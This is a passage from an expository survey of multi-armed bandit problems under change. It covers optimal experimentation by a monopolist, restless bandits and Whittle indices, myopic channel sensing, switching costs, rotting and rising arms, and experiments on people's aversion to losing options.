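FIDS is also hard to compute because the number of possible sequences of best arms grows exponentially with the horizon. For larger problems, Song and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the policy from data, looking only a few steps ahead.

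### A monopolist facing switching demand

Economists studied optimal experimentation under a known law of change well before these algorithms appeared. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) models a monopolist whose demand curve changes at random times. She does not know which curve currently applies and wants to maximize discounted profits over an infinite horizon.

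"Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment" (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies a monopolist facing an unknown demand curve that changes at random. Her best policy falls into one of two very different regimes, depending on the discount rate and the rates at which demand switches. In one, she experiments to an extreme degree and tracks the current demand curve well. In the other, she experiments moderately, tracks it poorly, and eventually gets stuck using only some of the actions open to her. A slight change in the discount rate or a switching rate can move her from one regime to the other, which changes the best policy abruptly.

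A numerical example helps explain how such a jump can arise. Suppose that at price p the seller sells on average either 160 − 10p units (the steep curve) or 90 − 3p units (the flat curve). Actual sales vary randomly around that average, and she has no costs. The best price is 8 under the steep curve and 15 under the flat one. But at a price of 10 she sells 60 units on average under both curves, so she can't learn from her sales which one applies. This price also maximizes her immediate expected revenue when she gives the steep curve a probability of 3/7, because expected sales are then 120 − 6p.

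Suppose she holds this belief and considers moving her price a distance d away from 10. Her expected revenue falls by 6d². The two curves now predict sales that differ by 7d, and the speed at which she learns from noisy sales grows with the square of that difference, 49d². If a unit of learning is worth v to her, the net gain is

(49v − 6)d².

Both the cost and the amount learned grow with d², so no moderate experiment is best. She should stay at 10 if v is below 6/49 and move as far from 10 as her price range allows if v is above it. This calculation treats v as fixed, although v also depends on how she will set prices later.

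The discount rate affects exploration by changing v, the present value of the extra profit a seller earns by setting better prices once she knows more. A seller who discounts heavily gives those later profits little weight. Frequent switching also lowers v, because it leaves her less time to use what she has learned.

In the same example, the seller can get stuck charging too little. Suppose demand switches equally often in both directions, so that without new evidence her belief in the steep curve drifts toward ½. Suppose also that she is in the moderate regime and currently thinks the steep curve more likely. If demand becomes flat, her sales gradually lower that belief toward 3/7 and her price rises toward 10. But she learns less from her sales as her price approaches 10, and her belief keeps drifting back toward ½. If she adjusts her price continuously, her belief never falls below 3/7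 and she never charges more than 10. She then earns at most 600 per period while demand is flat, although a price of 15 would earn 675.

A seller in the extreme regime avoids this by skipping prices near 10. When her belief passes 3/7, she switches from a price well below 10 to one well above it, so her sales stay informative and she notices when demand changes.

Unlike the commuter who loses a parking permit, the trapped seller still has her other option and could charge 15 on any day. She never finds enough evidence to make a high price look worthwhile, and getting it would cost her more than she expects to gain. The trap is therefore part of the best policy for a sufficiently impatient seller. The seller in Keskin and Zeevi (2015), by contrast, keeps charging test prices until the end, because her policy has to limit the worst-case loss and late revenue counts as much as early revenue.

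*Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly*, also by Keller and Rady, models a similar choice for two competing firms. Customers sometimes see the firms' products as close substitutes and sometimes as very different, and the firms learn more from their sales about customers' current view when their prices are further apart. If this information is worth little, both firms charge the same price. They are most likely to experiment with different prices when the market changes at an intermediate speed, which is also when the commuter makes the most trials.

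## Restless bandits

In the last section, the commuter chose between one uncertain route and one with a known success rate, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. With many uncertain arms, an exact solution needs a decision for every combination of their states, and 100 arms with ten states each have 10^100 combinations. An index policy avoids this by computing a number for each arm separately and choosing the arms with the highest numbers. In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed such an index for arms that change whether or not the agent chooses them.

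*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews Whittle's model and the work that followed. The model has N arms with known rewards and laws of motion. At each step the agent sees the state of every arm and chooses exactly m arms. Then all the arms can change state, and the choice may affect how they change. If the agent cannot see an arm's state, its belief about the arm takes the place of the state.

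Suppose a parcel firm has 20 drivers and serves 100 villages, each behind a railway crossing that is either open or blocked. The probability that a crossing is open depends on its previous state. A driver who finds the crossing open delivers a parcel, and one who finds it blocked turns back. The firm learns the state of a crossing only by sending a driver there, but all 100 crossings keep changing, including those no driver visits.

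### Rested arms and the Gittins index

If unchosen arms stay frozen and the agent picks one arm at a time, an index policy is exactly optimal. John Gittins and David Jones proved this in the early 1970s for discounted rewards. The Gittins index of an arm in state x is

G(x) = max (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of steps until stopping),

where the maximum is over all rules for when to stop playing the arm.

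If a crossing is equally likely to be open forever or blocked forever, and the discount factor is 0.9, the best rule is to stop at the first failure. The expected discounted reward is ½ × 10 = 5, and the expected discounted number of steps is ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5. The index is therefore 5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.91, the same as the threshold in the last section.

Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, proves the theorem with a story about a golfer who plays several balls. In terms of rewards, the argument runs as follows:

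1. Suppose each arm has an owner who charges a fee per play. The arm's index is the highest fee at which a player would still play at least once, given that she may stop whenever she likes. At that fee she expects to break even.
2. When the arm falls into a state so poor that she would stop, the owner lowers the fee to the new index. Fees therefore never rise, and no way of playing the arms gives her an expected profit. Her expected reward is at most the fees she expects to pay.
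3. If she always plays the arm with the highest fee, she breaks even exactly, because she never leaves an arm while it is worth more than its fee. She also pays the highest fees first, which makes their discounted total as large as possible. Her expected reward therefore equals the upper limit for any policy.

The last step treats each arm's fees as a fixed sequence. This is correct for rested arms, because an arm is in the same state at its tenth play whether that play happens today or next year. Policies then differ only in how they merge the sequences, and the index policy merges them in descending order. If unchosen arms change state, the fees depend on when the player returns to each arm, so there are no fixed sequences to merge.

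The second step also fails. Suppose the owner of a crossing that changes with q = 0.1 lowers the fee after the commuter finds it blocked. If the commuter stays away for 20 mornings, the chance that the crossing is open rises from 5 to 44 percent and she still pays the reduced fee, so she can profit just by waiting.

### A payment for leaving an arm alone

Whittle relaxed the limit of m arms per step to apply only on average, so the agent may choose more than m arms on some steps and fewer on others. Every policy that obeys the strict limit also obeys the average one, so the best reward in the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the best reward in the original.

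To solve the relaxed problem, one attaches a payment λ to leaving an arm alone. The arms no longer compete for places, and the agent can treat each one separately by maximizing the long-run average of

(reward from the arm) + λ × (1 if it leaves the arm alone, 0 if it chooses it).

The agent chooses more than m arms on average if λ is too low, and fewer if it is too high. At the right value, it chooses m on average. Every policy that chooses m arms on average receives the same average payment, λ(N − m) per step, so the one that maximizes reward plus payments also maximizes reward among these policies.

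For the parcel firm with q = 0.1, the right payment is about 0.90. With that payment, the firm sends a driver back to a blocked crossing after 44 or 45 mornings and keeps using an open one until it is blocked. This takes an average of 20 drivers each morning, and 90.8 percent of them deliver their parcel. No policy that sends exactly 20 drivers every morning can deliver a higher percentage in the long run.

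The Whittle index of an arm in a given state is the payment for leaving the arm alone that makes the agent indifferent between doing so and choosing it. Whittle proposed choosing the m arms with the highest indices at each step of the original problem. For rested arms with discounting, this index equals the Gittins index. In the commuter's problem, the highway's success rate s acts as the payment, since she receives it whenever she leaves the crossing alone. The threshold 1/(1 + q) is thus the crossing's index at even odds.

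For q = 0.1 without discounting, the index takes these values:

| Last observation | Chance the crossing is open | Break-even payment if she could not try later | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked yesterday | 5% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Blocked 5 mornings ago | 20% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Blocked 10 mornings ago | 33% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Blocked 15 mornings ago | 40% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Long ago | 50% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
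| Open yesterday | 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The break-even payment in the third column is usually far above the chance that the crossing is open, and the difference is again the value of information. The index is lower than the break-even payment whenever waiting would improve her odds. Ten mornings after a failure, trying the crossing is better than taking a highway that succeeds 80 percent of the time, but waiting five more mornings before trying it is better still.

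In the first and last rows, the index equals the expected reward of the next trip. At a payment of 0.05, she would drive to the crossing tomorrow whatever she saw today, and at 0.95 she would stop going from tomorrow on. In both cases today's observation cannot change a later decision, so only today's reward counts.

More generally, the index equals the current payoff if the agent sees every arm's state regardless of its choices and those choices do not affect how the states change. Choosing the arms with the highest current payoffs is then optimal, for the same reason as when the agent knows all the mean rewards in advance. Looking ahead matters only if choosing an arm reveals information or changes the arm's future, as when arms improve or wear out with use.

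### When an arm has no index

The index makes sense only if raising the payment never makes the agent choose an arm in a state where it would otherwise have left the arm alone. Whittle called arms with this property indexable. Some arms lack it, even though it sounds obvious.

Consider a machine on a three-day cycle. A technician who visits on day 1 earns 6, and visits on days 2 and 3 then earn nothing. If she skips day 1, a visit on each of the other two days earns 5. She also receives a payment for every day without a visit. Her best totals for the cycle are:

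| Payment per day without a visit | If she visits on day 1 | If she skips day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 16 | 15 |
| 7 | 20 | 21 |

She should skip day 1 if the payment is 0, visit if it is 5, and skip if it is 7. Raising the payment from 0 to 5 makes the visit attractive because visiting on day 1 frees the next two days. Since the best choice changes twice as the payment rises, no single number can describe how urgent the machine is on day 1.

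Weber calls the general conditions for indexability "somewhat mysterious". Researchers usually prove indexability for one type of arm at a time. According to Niño-Mora, they typically show that the best policy for a single arm has a simple form, such as a threshold, and that the threshold moves in one direction as the payment rises. Some papers assume the simple form without proving it.

An agent can also avoid computing the index by solving the relaxed problem as a linear program, whose variables are the fractions of time an arm spends in each state under each action. It then gives priority to arms in states where the solution always chooses them, followed by arms in states where it sometimes does. Such priority rules include Whittle's as a special case and do not require indexability.

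### Hard in general, easier with many arms

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. The result holds even if every arm changes state deterministically.

Whittle conjectured that his policy would nevertheless become nearly optimal as N and m grow in proportion. With many arms, their random moves largely cancel out. The relaxed policy would use about 20 of the firm's drivers on most mornings, and deviations shrink relative to the firm's size as it grows. Enforcing the strict limit therefore changes few decisions.

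Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, showed that the best reward per arm under the strict limit approaches the relaxed bound. As N grows, the fractions of arms in each state follow an almost deterministic path. Weber and Weiss proved that the index policy also approaches the bound under the further condition that this path settles at the same equilibrium from every starting point.

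The fractions can instead circle the equilibrium forever. Weber gives an example with four states in which the index policy earns 9.9993 per arm, while the relaxed policy earns 10. The loss is less than a hundredth of a percent, but it does not vanish as the number of arms grows.

Later researchers looked for policies that do not depend on this condition, which is hard to check. Hong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Bandits with Average Reward*, simulate a virtual copy of each arm that follows the relaxed policy, and steer the real arms toward their copies. The shortfall per arm is of order 1/√N. In discrete time, they still have to assume that real and virtual arms can synchronize.

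The same four researchers removed that assumption a year later in *Unichain and Aperiodicity are Sufficient for Asymptotic Optimality of Average-Reward Restless Bandits* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Under their method, a subset of arms follows the relaxed policy as closely as the limit allows, and the subset grows until it includes nearly all the arms. The proof requires only that a single arm under the relaxed policy settles into one long-run pattern, without cycling at a fixed period. The researchers also found that in some classes of randomly generated problems with sparse transitions and rewards, up to 20 percent violated the older condition.

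A shortfall of order 1/√N halves when the number of arms quadruples. Gast and co-authors had shown that the shortfall of priority rules can shrink exponentially in N, but they needed an even stronger version of the equilibrium condition. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) obtains the exponential rate under conditions that are easier to check. Its policy uses a priority rule for arms whose states are already distributed almost as in the relaxed solution, and steers the remaining arms toward that distribution.

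The faster rate is possible because small deviations in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose there is exactly one state in which the relaxed policy sometimes chooses an arm and sometimes leaves it alone. The agent chooses fewer arms from this state when slightly too many are in higher-priority states, and more when there are too few. Near the equilibrium, reward then changes in proportion to the deviations, which average out.

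This works only if the priority rule brings small deviations back toward the equilibrium. For a large class of problems where it does not, Hong and colleagues prove that every policy falls short of the relaxed bound by at least order 1/√N. This includes the optimal policy, so a policy with a shortfall of this order may still be close to optimal.

*Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) extends the theory to arms that differ from one another, and *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) extends it to arms with more than two possible actions.

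### Choosing a communication channel

In one well-studied restless bandit, the agent never needs to look ahead. A radio user picks one of n channels at each step and earns 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. A good channel stays good with probability p₁₁, and a bad one becomes good with probability p₀₁. The user sees only the state of the channel it picks. If ω is its current probability that a channel is good, its probability for the next step is

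- p₁₁ if it picked the channel and found it good,
- p₀₁ if it picked the channel and found it bad,
- ωp₁₁ + (1 − ω)p₀₁ if it did not pick the channel.

The railway crossing is such a channel, with p₁₁ = 1 − q/2 and p₀₁ = q/2.

A myopic user picks the channel most likely to be good now. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2007) proved that this policy is optimal for two independent channels with the same transition probabilities, and conjectured that it is optimal for any number of them. *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) proved the conjecture for positively correlated channels, meaning p₁₁ ≥ p₀₁. The result holds for finite and infinite horizons, with or without discounting.

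The myopic policy is also simple in this case. The user stays on a channel while it is good, and when it turns bad, moves to the next channel on a list and puts the bad one at the bottom. After the start, the user does not need to know the transition probabilities. If the commuter had two routes over separate crossings with q = 0.1, she would switch routes after every failure and arrive on time on 72.5 percent of mornings. Someone who could see both crossings in advance would be on time on 75 percent.

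To see why looking ahead adds nothing, suppose one of two crossings is open and the other is blocked, and the commuter must decide which to try first. If she tries the blocked one, she loses the success she would have had today at the open one, but she learns to leave the blocked crossing until last, which may save her a wasted trip later.

Ahmad and colleagues bound the later gain from trying the less promising channel first. They compare two users who cycle through the channels in the same order, with one starting a place behind the other. Each user moves on only after finding a bad channel. For any sequence of channel states, the difference in starting place gains a user at most one success. Trying a bad channel instead of a good one therefore loses one success now and gains at most one later. If both channels are in the same state, the choice makes no difference, so the user should try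 the one more likely to be good.

Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, explain the result in terms of indices. They prove that these channels are indexable and give a formula for the index. For a positively correlated channel without discounting, the index is ω/(1 − p₁₁ + ω) when ω lies between its long-run average and p₁₁. The index always rises with ω, so identical channels rank in the same order by index as by current payoff, and the value of information never changes that order.

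The order can change if the channels differ. The highway is in effect a channel with p₁₁ = p₀₁ = 0.8, and its index is always 0.8. In the long run, a myopic commuter stays on the highway and skips the trials that the index policy makes. For q = 0.1, these trials raise her success rate from 80 to 83.4 percent. In a simulation by Liu and Zhao with seven channels of different speeds and transition probabilities, the index policy was close to optimal and the myopic policy did much worse.

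Myopic choice can also fail for identical channels if each is negatively correlated over time, so that a good channel is likely to be bad next. Ahmad and colleagues prove that myopic choice is still optimal for up to three channels, or for any number if the discount factor is at most ½. They also give an example with four channels where it fails. A good channel stays good with probability p₁₁ = 0.1, a bad one becomes good with probability p₀₁ = 0.9, four steps remain, and the channels are good with probabilities 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Starting with the best channel gives an expected total reward of 2.4019, while starting with the second-best gives 2.4030. The example disproves the general conjecture, although the loss is only about 0.05 percent.

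*On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* (2011) gives two more counterexamples for the case where the user can sense several channels at once. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) brings the known positive results together in one set of conditions.

### Arms that follow Brownian motion

In *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, Slivkins and Upfal study arms that drift at random instead of switching between two states. Each of the k arms has a mean reward between 0 and 1 that moves at every step by a random amount with standard deviation σ and bounces back at the ends of the range. They measure the long-run dynamic regret per step rather than look for the optimal policy.

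If the agent sees the exact mean of the arm it plays, the regret per step is of order kσ², up to logarithmic factors, as long as k is not too large relative to 1/√σ. No policy can achieve a lower order. The means of the two best arms are within about σ of each other on a fraction of steps proportional to kσ. On those steps, either arm may be ahead by about σ at the next step, and the agent cannot know which, so its expected loss is of order σ. Multiplying this loss by the fraction of steps gives kσ².

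The algorithm that achieves this rate plays the current leader at least every other step. It marks another arm as suspicious once that arm has had time to catch up. In t steps, a mean typically moves by about σ√t, so an arm that was d behind when last played becomes suspicious after about (d/σ)² steps. With σ = 0.001 and ignoring a logarithmic factor, that is 100 steps for an arm 0.01 behind and 10,000 steps for an arm 0.1 behind. A simpler algorithm tests all arms at fixed intervals and plays the best one in between. Its regret is proportional to σ instead of σ² because it tests arms that are far behind as often as those close to the leader.

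If the agent sees only noisy rewards, Slivkins and Upfal's bound rises to order kσ. For ten arms and σ = 0.001, this is about 0.01 per step, compared with 0.00001 when the agent sees the means. Noise limits how precisely the agent can know a drifting mean. Estimating the mean to within ε takes about 1/ε² plays, during which it moves by about σ/ε. The two errors balance at ε = √σ, or about 0.03, so the agent often cannot tell which of two arms is better when their means are this close.

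For the same speed of change, the worst-case formula (KV/T)^(1/3) gives more than 0.2 regret per step. Brownian arms are easier because their moves partly cancel out and the best arm is usually well ahead of the others. It is unclear whether kσ is the best possible rate with noisy rewards, since the only lower bound Slivkins and Upfal prove for that case is kσ².

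## Switching costs and options that disappear

In most of the problems so far, the agent can switch arms without penalty, and an arm it leaves alone stays available. Many real choices are more restricted. A firm that changes suppliers has to end one contract and negotiate another, and a skill fades without practice. When choices have lasting effects like these, the best action today can depend on the future even if the agent knows every current reward.

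### Why good policies stay put

Suppose that the commuter has to register for a different toll pass each time she changes routes, and that this switching cost is equivalent to one late arrival. She is on the highway, where she arrives on time with probability 0.7. On the river road, the probability is 0.8 for the next 15 mornings and 0.6 after that. Moving there for those 15 mornings would gain her 1.5 on-time arrivals on average, but switching there and back would lose her the equivalent of 2, so she should stay. If the river road's probability were going to remain 0.8, she should move as long as she had more than ten mornings left. Tracking uses only today's success rates, which are the same in both cases, so it makes the same choice in both and is wrong in one.

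Switching costs also make learning harder. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies a player who incurs a cost of one unit for each switch, while an adversary fixes all the losses in advance. It defines regret as static regret plus the total switching cost.

One method plays the same arm for a block of B steps and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on the block totals. If each switch costs 1, the switching costs over T/B blocks are at most T/B, and the regret from learning is about √(KTB). The two are equal when B = (T/K)^(1/3), and each is then K^(1/3)T^(2/3). For ten arms and a million steps, the blocks are about 46 steps long, and switching and learning add about 21,500 each. Without switching costs, the regret would be about 3,200. These figures omit constant factors.

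Dekel and colleagues proved that no policy can do much better, since the regret must grow like K^(1/3)T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. It grows this fast because the player has to switch arms to learn. A player who sees the losses of all arms after every step can keep regret, including switching costs, to about √(T ln K), or 1,500 in the example.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives an earlier construction in which the losses of two arms follow the same random walk, except that one arm's loss is always lower by a small amount ε. A player who stays on one arm sees only a random walk and learns nothing about which arm is better. Switching lets the player compare the arms, but the walk's latest random step adds noise to the comparison, so the player needs about 1/ε² switches to tell them apart. With ε = 0.01 and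 a million steps, the switching fees come to about 10,000. A player who switches much less often may stay on the worse arm and incur up to 10,000 in extra losses.

In this construction, the losses can wander far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues fixed this by building each loss from the loss at an earlier step plus fresh noise. The earlier step's number is the current step's number with the last 1 in its binary form changed to a 0. Step 180, for example, is 10110100 in binary, so its loss is linked to that of step 176, which is 10110000. With a million steps, no chain of these links is longer than 20, so the losses do not wander far. At most 20 links also connect steps before any given moment to steps after it, which limits how much a player can learn from one switch.

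The same paper proves that any algorithm with guaranteed regret of order √T when switching is free must sometimes switch on the order of T times, up to logarithmic factors. A firm limit on switches also increases regret. According to *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (2018), a player allowed at most S switches has worst-case regret of at least order T√(K/S). In the running example, that is 100,000 with a limit of 1,000 switches and about 32,000 with a limit of 10,000.

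*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) determined the exact rate, which is lower than that of simple blocks by a factor of (ln(2 + T/K))^(2/3). This factor is about 5 in the running example, although the constants may offset part of it. Gan's algorithm also uses blocks but switches up to four times at random moments within each. It gives the most weight to losses just before and after a switch, where the comparison between arms is sharpest.

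The exponent of ⅔ also appeared in the regret bound of Besbes and colleagues, but for a different reason. In their problem, the player can switch arms without penalty, but what the player learns goes out of date as the rewards change. With switching costs, regret is high even if the best arm stays the same throughout, because every useful comparison between arms requires a switch that adds to the player's loss.

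### An index cannot include the way back

Switching costs also undermine index policies. The Gittins index of an arm depends only on that arm, and choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal when arms are rested and switching is free. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) proves that no index is optimal for all such problems once switching has a cost, even if the cost is the same for every arm and the index can depend on whether the arm is already in use.

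If the arms have fixed, known payoffs, an agent with discount factor γ and switching fee c should switch only if the new arm yields at least c(1 − γ) more per step than the old one. For a fee of 5 and γ = 0.99, the required difference is 0.05. If the payoffs are uncertain, the agent may later want to switch back. The fee for returning matters only if the agent might return, which depends on the other arms. An index for a single arm cannot take those other arms into account.

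In Banks and Sundaram's numerical example, the discount factor and the switching fee are both ½. Each of two arms pays either 1 forever or 0 forever, and one play reveals which. The agent is currently using arm A, which is good with probability 3/17 (about 0.18), while arm B is good with probability 0.54. Comparing each arm with known arms would give A an index of 0.300 and B an index of 0.302, so an index policy would move to B. But the expected total is 0.592 if the agent tries A first and 0.580 if it moves to B at once.

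B's index is too high here because it includes the value of switching to a decent known arm if B turns out to be worthless. Returning to arm A is not worth the fee, so in a choice between A and B, B's index should be only 0.290.

If the agent incurs a switching cost only the first time it uses an arm, an optimal index exists, as Banks and Sundaram note. For repeated switching costs, Asawa and Teneketzis proposed giving each arm a continuation index, which is its Gittins index, and a separate switching index. Together, the two indices only partly describe the optimal policy. *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* presents a faster way to compute them.

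### Arms that wear out

A choice can also have lasting effects by changing the arm itself. The reward of a rested rotting arm, for example, falls with each pull. If the agent knows the rewards and switching is free, it should be greedy and always take the highest available reward, because it never has to pass over a large reward to reach a larger one later. Suppose one arm gives rewards of 10, 7 and 4 on its first three pulls and another gives 8, 6 and 5. With four pulls, a greedy agent collects 10, 8, 7 and 6. These are the four largest rewards, so no policy can do better.

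Learning about such arms is also relatively easy. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) measures regret against the best division of pulls among the arms, a more demanding benchmark than the best single arm. A later method, RAW-UCB, averages each arm's last one, two, three or more rewards, adds a margin of error to each average, and uses the lowest total as the arm's score. If rewards only fall, each total is a valid upper limit for the next reward, so the lowest is the most informative. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* proves that RAW-UCB has nearly the best possible regret whether arms lose value through use or over time, and the method doesn't require specifying which.

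Greedy choice can fail badly when one arm wears out with use and another loses value over time. Suppose there are 100 steps. The first arm gives a reward of 1 on each of its first 50 pulls, whenever they occur, and nothing afterwards. The second arm gives 0.5 per pull during the first 50 steps and nothing afterwards. A greedy agent pulls the first arm for the first 50 steps, after which neither arm gives any reward, so it collects 50 in total. An agent that pulls the second arm for the first 50 steps and then switches to the first collects 75.

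An agent that does not know the future cannot rely on this order either, because the first arm might never wear out. In that case, starting with the second arm would earn 75 instead of 100. The same paper shows that when both kinds of decline are possible, any learner loses at least one eighth of a unit per step in the worst case.

Greedy choice can also fail if using one arm wears out another, as with the earlier robot, whose running damages the motors it needs for walking. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) represents these effects as a graph that links each arm to the arms it ages. With these effects, finding the best policy for declining rewards is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Greedy choice is still optimal if the arms form separate groups in which using any member ages the whole group equally.

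### Arms that improve

When arms improve with use, the best policy is to commit to one arm from the start. *Rising Rested Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) credits this theorem to Heidari and co-authors. Each pull of an arm earns more than the last, so giving all the pulls to one arm earns at least as much as any split.

The agent needs to know in advance which arm to commit to, but early rewards may not show which one is best. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) gives an extreme case in which one arm yields no reward for half the horizon and 1 per pull after that, while the other arms never yield any. The agent can't recognize the good arm until it has used half its pulls.

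The difficulty remains even if rewards rise at a steady or slowing rate, without sudden jumps. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls and two arms, each with a reward that starts at 0 and rises by 0.001 each time it is pulled. The first arm levels off at 0.5 after 500 pulls, while the second continues to 1. Committing to the first arm earns about 375, and committing to the second earns about 500. An agent that picked the first arm discovers the mistake only after 500 pulls. By then it is too late to switch, because staying would earn another 250, while starting the second arm from scratch would earn only about 125.

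Fiandri and colleagues prove that even when improvements diminish, every learner has a worst-case regret of at least T/64. Their algorithm can achieve regret of order T^(2/3) if the rewards level off quickly enough. Other work aims to guarantee a fraction of the best possible total reward. For k arms, *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) puts the best guarantees at a fraction of order 1/k without randomization and about 1/√k with it. With 100 arms, these fractions are 1 and 10 percent, ignoring constants.

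The value of keeping an option available depends heavily on whether the other arms get worse or better with use. An agent that expects arms to wear out will need its alternatives later, while one that expects them to improve should settle on one arm early, because each pull of another arm delays the main arm's improvement.

### Doors that close

An arm can also disappear if the agent neglects it, like the commuter's parking permit. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) used a computer game to test how people respond to this threat. Players had 100 clicks and three doors. Clicking on a door moved them into its room and paid nothing, while each click inside the room paid a random amount of money. In one version, all doors stayed available. In the other, a door shrank with every click elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks unless the player clicked on it first.

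In the first experiment, with 157 people, every room paid 3 cents per click on average. Players switched rooms an average of 7.5 times when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when they could vanish. Compared with staying in one room throughout, switching cost them 8 percent of their earnings with permanent doors and 14 percent with vanishing ones. As Shin and Ariely note, this alone does not show that the players made a mistake, because they had to discover what the rooms paid.

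The second experiment, with 105 people and 50 clicks, addressed this objection by telling some players that all three rooms had the same average and letting others practice first. Both groups switched somewhat less than players without this information, but the effect of the threat did not change significantly. Players facing the threat kept returning to their least favorite room until about click 27, compared with click 10 for the others. They also made more single-click visits, each of which used three clicks in total and revealed very little.

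Making the cost of switching more obvious did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, some players also paid 3 cents in cash for every switch, which doubled the cost. Averaged over both cost levels, players switched 13.3 times when options could disappear and 5.4 times when they could not.

In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave people nine doors and 300 clicks, expecting them to let some doors go more easily. When all doors had the same average reward, people still kept four to six of them. Rotating among five doors takes at least five door clicks in every 15, which loses a third of the possible points. When the doors averaged 1, 3 or 5 points, people kept only one to three, so they were willing to lose options that were clearly worse. The study had only 32 participants, eight in each version, and their behavior varied greatly. Even with permanent doors of equal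 value, two of the eight kept exploring to the end, while the other six settled down.

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, asked whether expecting options to wear out or improve affects how often people switch. They had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos. One casino supposedly lowered a machine's payoffs with use, another raised them, and the third kept them constant. In fact, average payoffs did not change with use in any casino. When students believed payoffs were constant, they switched rooms 5.5 times without the threat of losing options and 8.9 times with it. They switched more when they expected machines to wear out and less when they expected them to improve, and the threat had its largest effect when they expected wear.

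These differences follow the theory of rotting and rising arms. Neth and colleagues suggest that keeping options open is a sensible habit when food patches and other resources run out. They also told students that a machine's payoffs reset whenever the player left the room, which may have strengthened the effect because leaving a declining machine would restore it. The threat still increased switching somewhat when students expected improvement, so beliefs about wear do not explain the whole effect.

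### Vanishing options that drift

In the door games, a room's average payoff never changed, so once players knew the averages they had no reason to keep a worse room. If payoffs drift, a poor option may become the best one later. *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018) combined drift with the threat of disappearance in two experiments. In such a task, keeping a weak option can be worth the payoff given up to keep it.

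Suppose an option disappears after 15 clicks in a row on other options, and yields 20 points less per click than the best one. Clicking it once every 15 clicks keeps it available but loses 20 points each time. If it later became the best option and led by 20 points for ten clicks, it would bring in an extra 200 points, so the click is worth making only if the chance of this is above 10 percent. Near the end of the game, too few clicks remain for any likely lead to make up for the lost points.

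The chance depends on the rate of drift. Suppose each option's payoff changes at every click by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 15 clicks remain after the refresh. Even a player who could always see which of the two options was ahead would gain only about 5 points on average from keeping the weaker one. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the gain would be about 40, twice the cost. Real players gain less because they see only the payoff of the option they choose, and because other options may take the lead.

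Faster drift does not always make a refresh more worthwhile. If the options start out equal and only drift separates them, doubling the drift doubles both the typical gap between them and the typical size of a reversal. The reward given up during a refresh and the expected gain from it then rise together.

Navarro and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a model that uses a Kalman filter to estimate each option's current payoff. The filter also tracks the uncertainty of each estimate, which grows while an option goes unused. The model then chooses by Thompson sampling. It described people's choices very well when options could not vanish, but people departed from it systematically when options could vanish.

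The model ignores the possibility that options disappear, so it tests an option only to learn its current payoff, never to keep it available. An optimal player would account for the vanishing rule and, by the arithmetic above, might keep more options than the model does, at least when drift is fast. People's departures from the model therefore show that they respond to the threat of losing options, but not that they value those options too highly.

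### Loss aversion or caution

Shin and Ariely believe that people keep options because losing one is unpleasant in itself. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 91 people, in which some players could bring back a vanished door. For one group, a single click restored the door and moved the player into the room. Entering a permanent door also took one click, so these players lost nothing by letting a door vanish.

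Players who could bring back a vanished door still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players with permanent doors and 12.8 for players who could not bring a door back. Roughly two thirds of the extra switching remained when a vanished door was as easy to enter as any other. This is good evidence against a simple wish for flexibility as the explanation, though each group had only about 18 people. The difference between 10.4 and 12.8 was not statistically significant, so flexibility may have played some part or none.

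A second piece of evidence, from the second experiment, is weaker. Players were four times as likely to abandon a less-visited room first. Shin and Ariely take this as a sign of attachment to familiar rooms, since a player seeking information should keep the less familiar one. But people also spend more time in rooms they like, so they would abandon the others first even without attachment.

The alternative explanation is that people are hedging. Someone who cannot predict how payoffs will drift, and therefore what an option will be worth, may reasonably keep any option that is not clearly hopeless. This fits the study by Ejova and colleagues, in which people readily dropped bad doors. It would also explain why students kept more rooms open when they expected machines to wear out.

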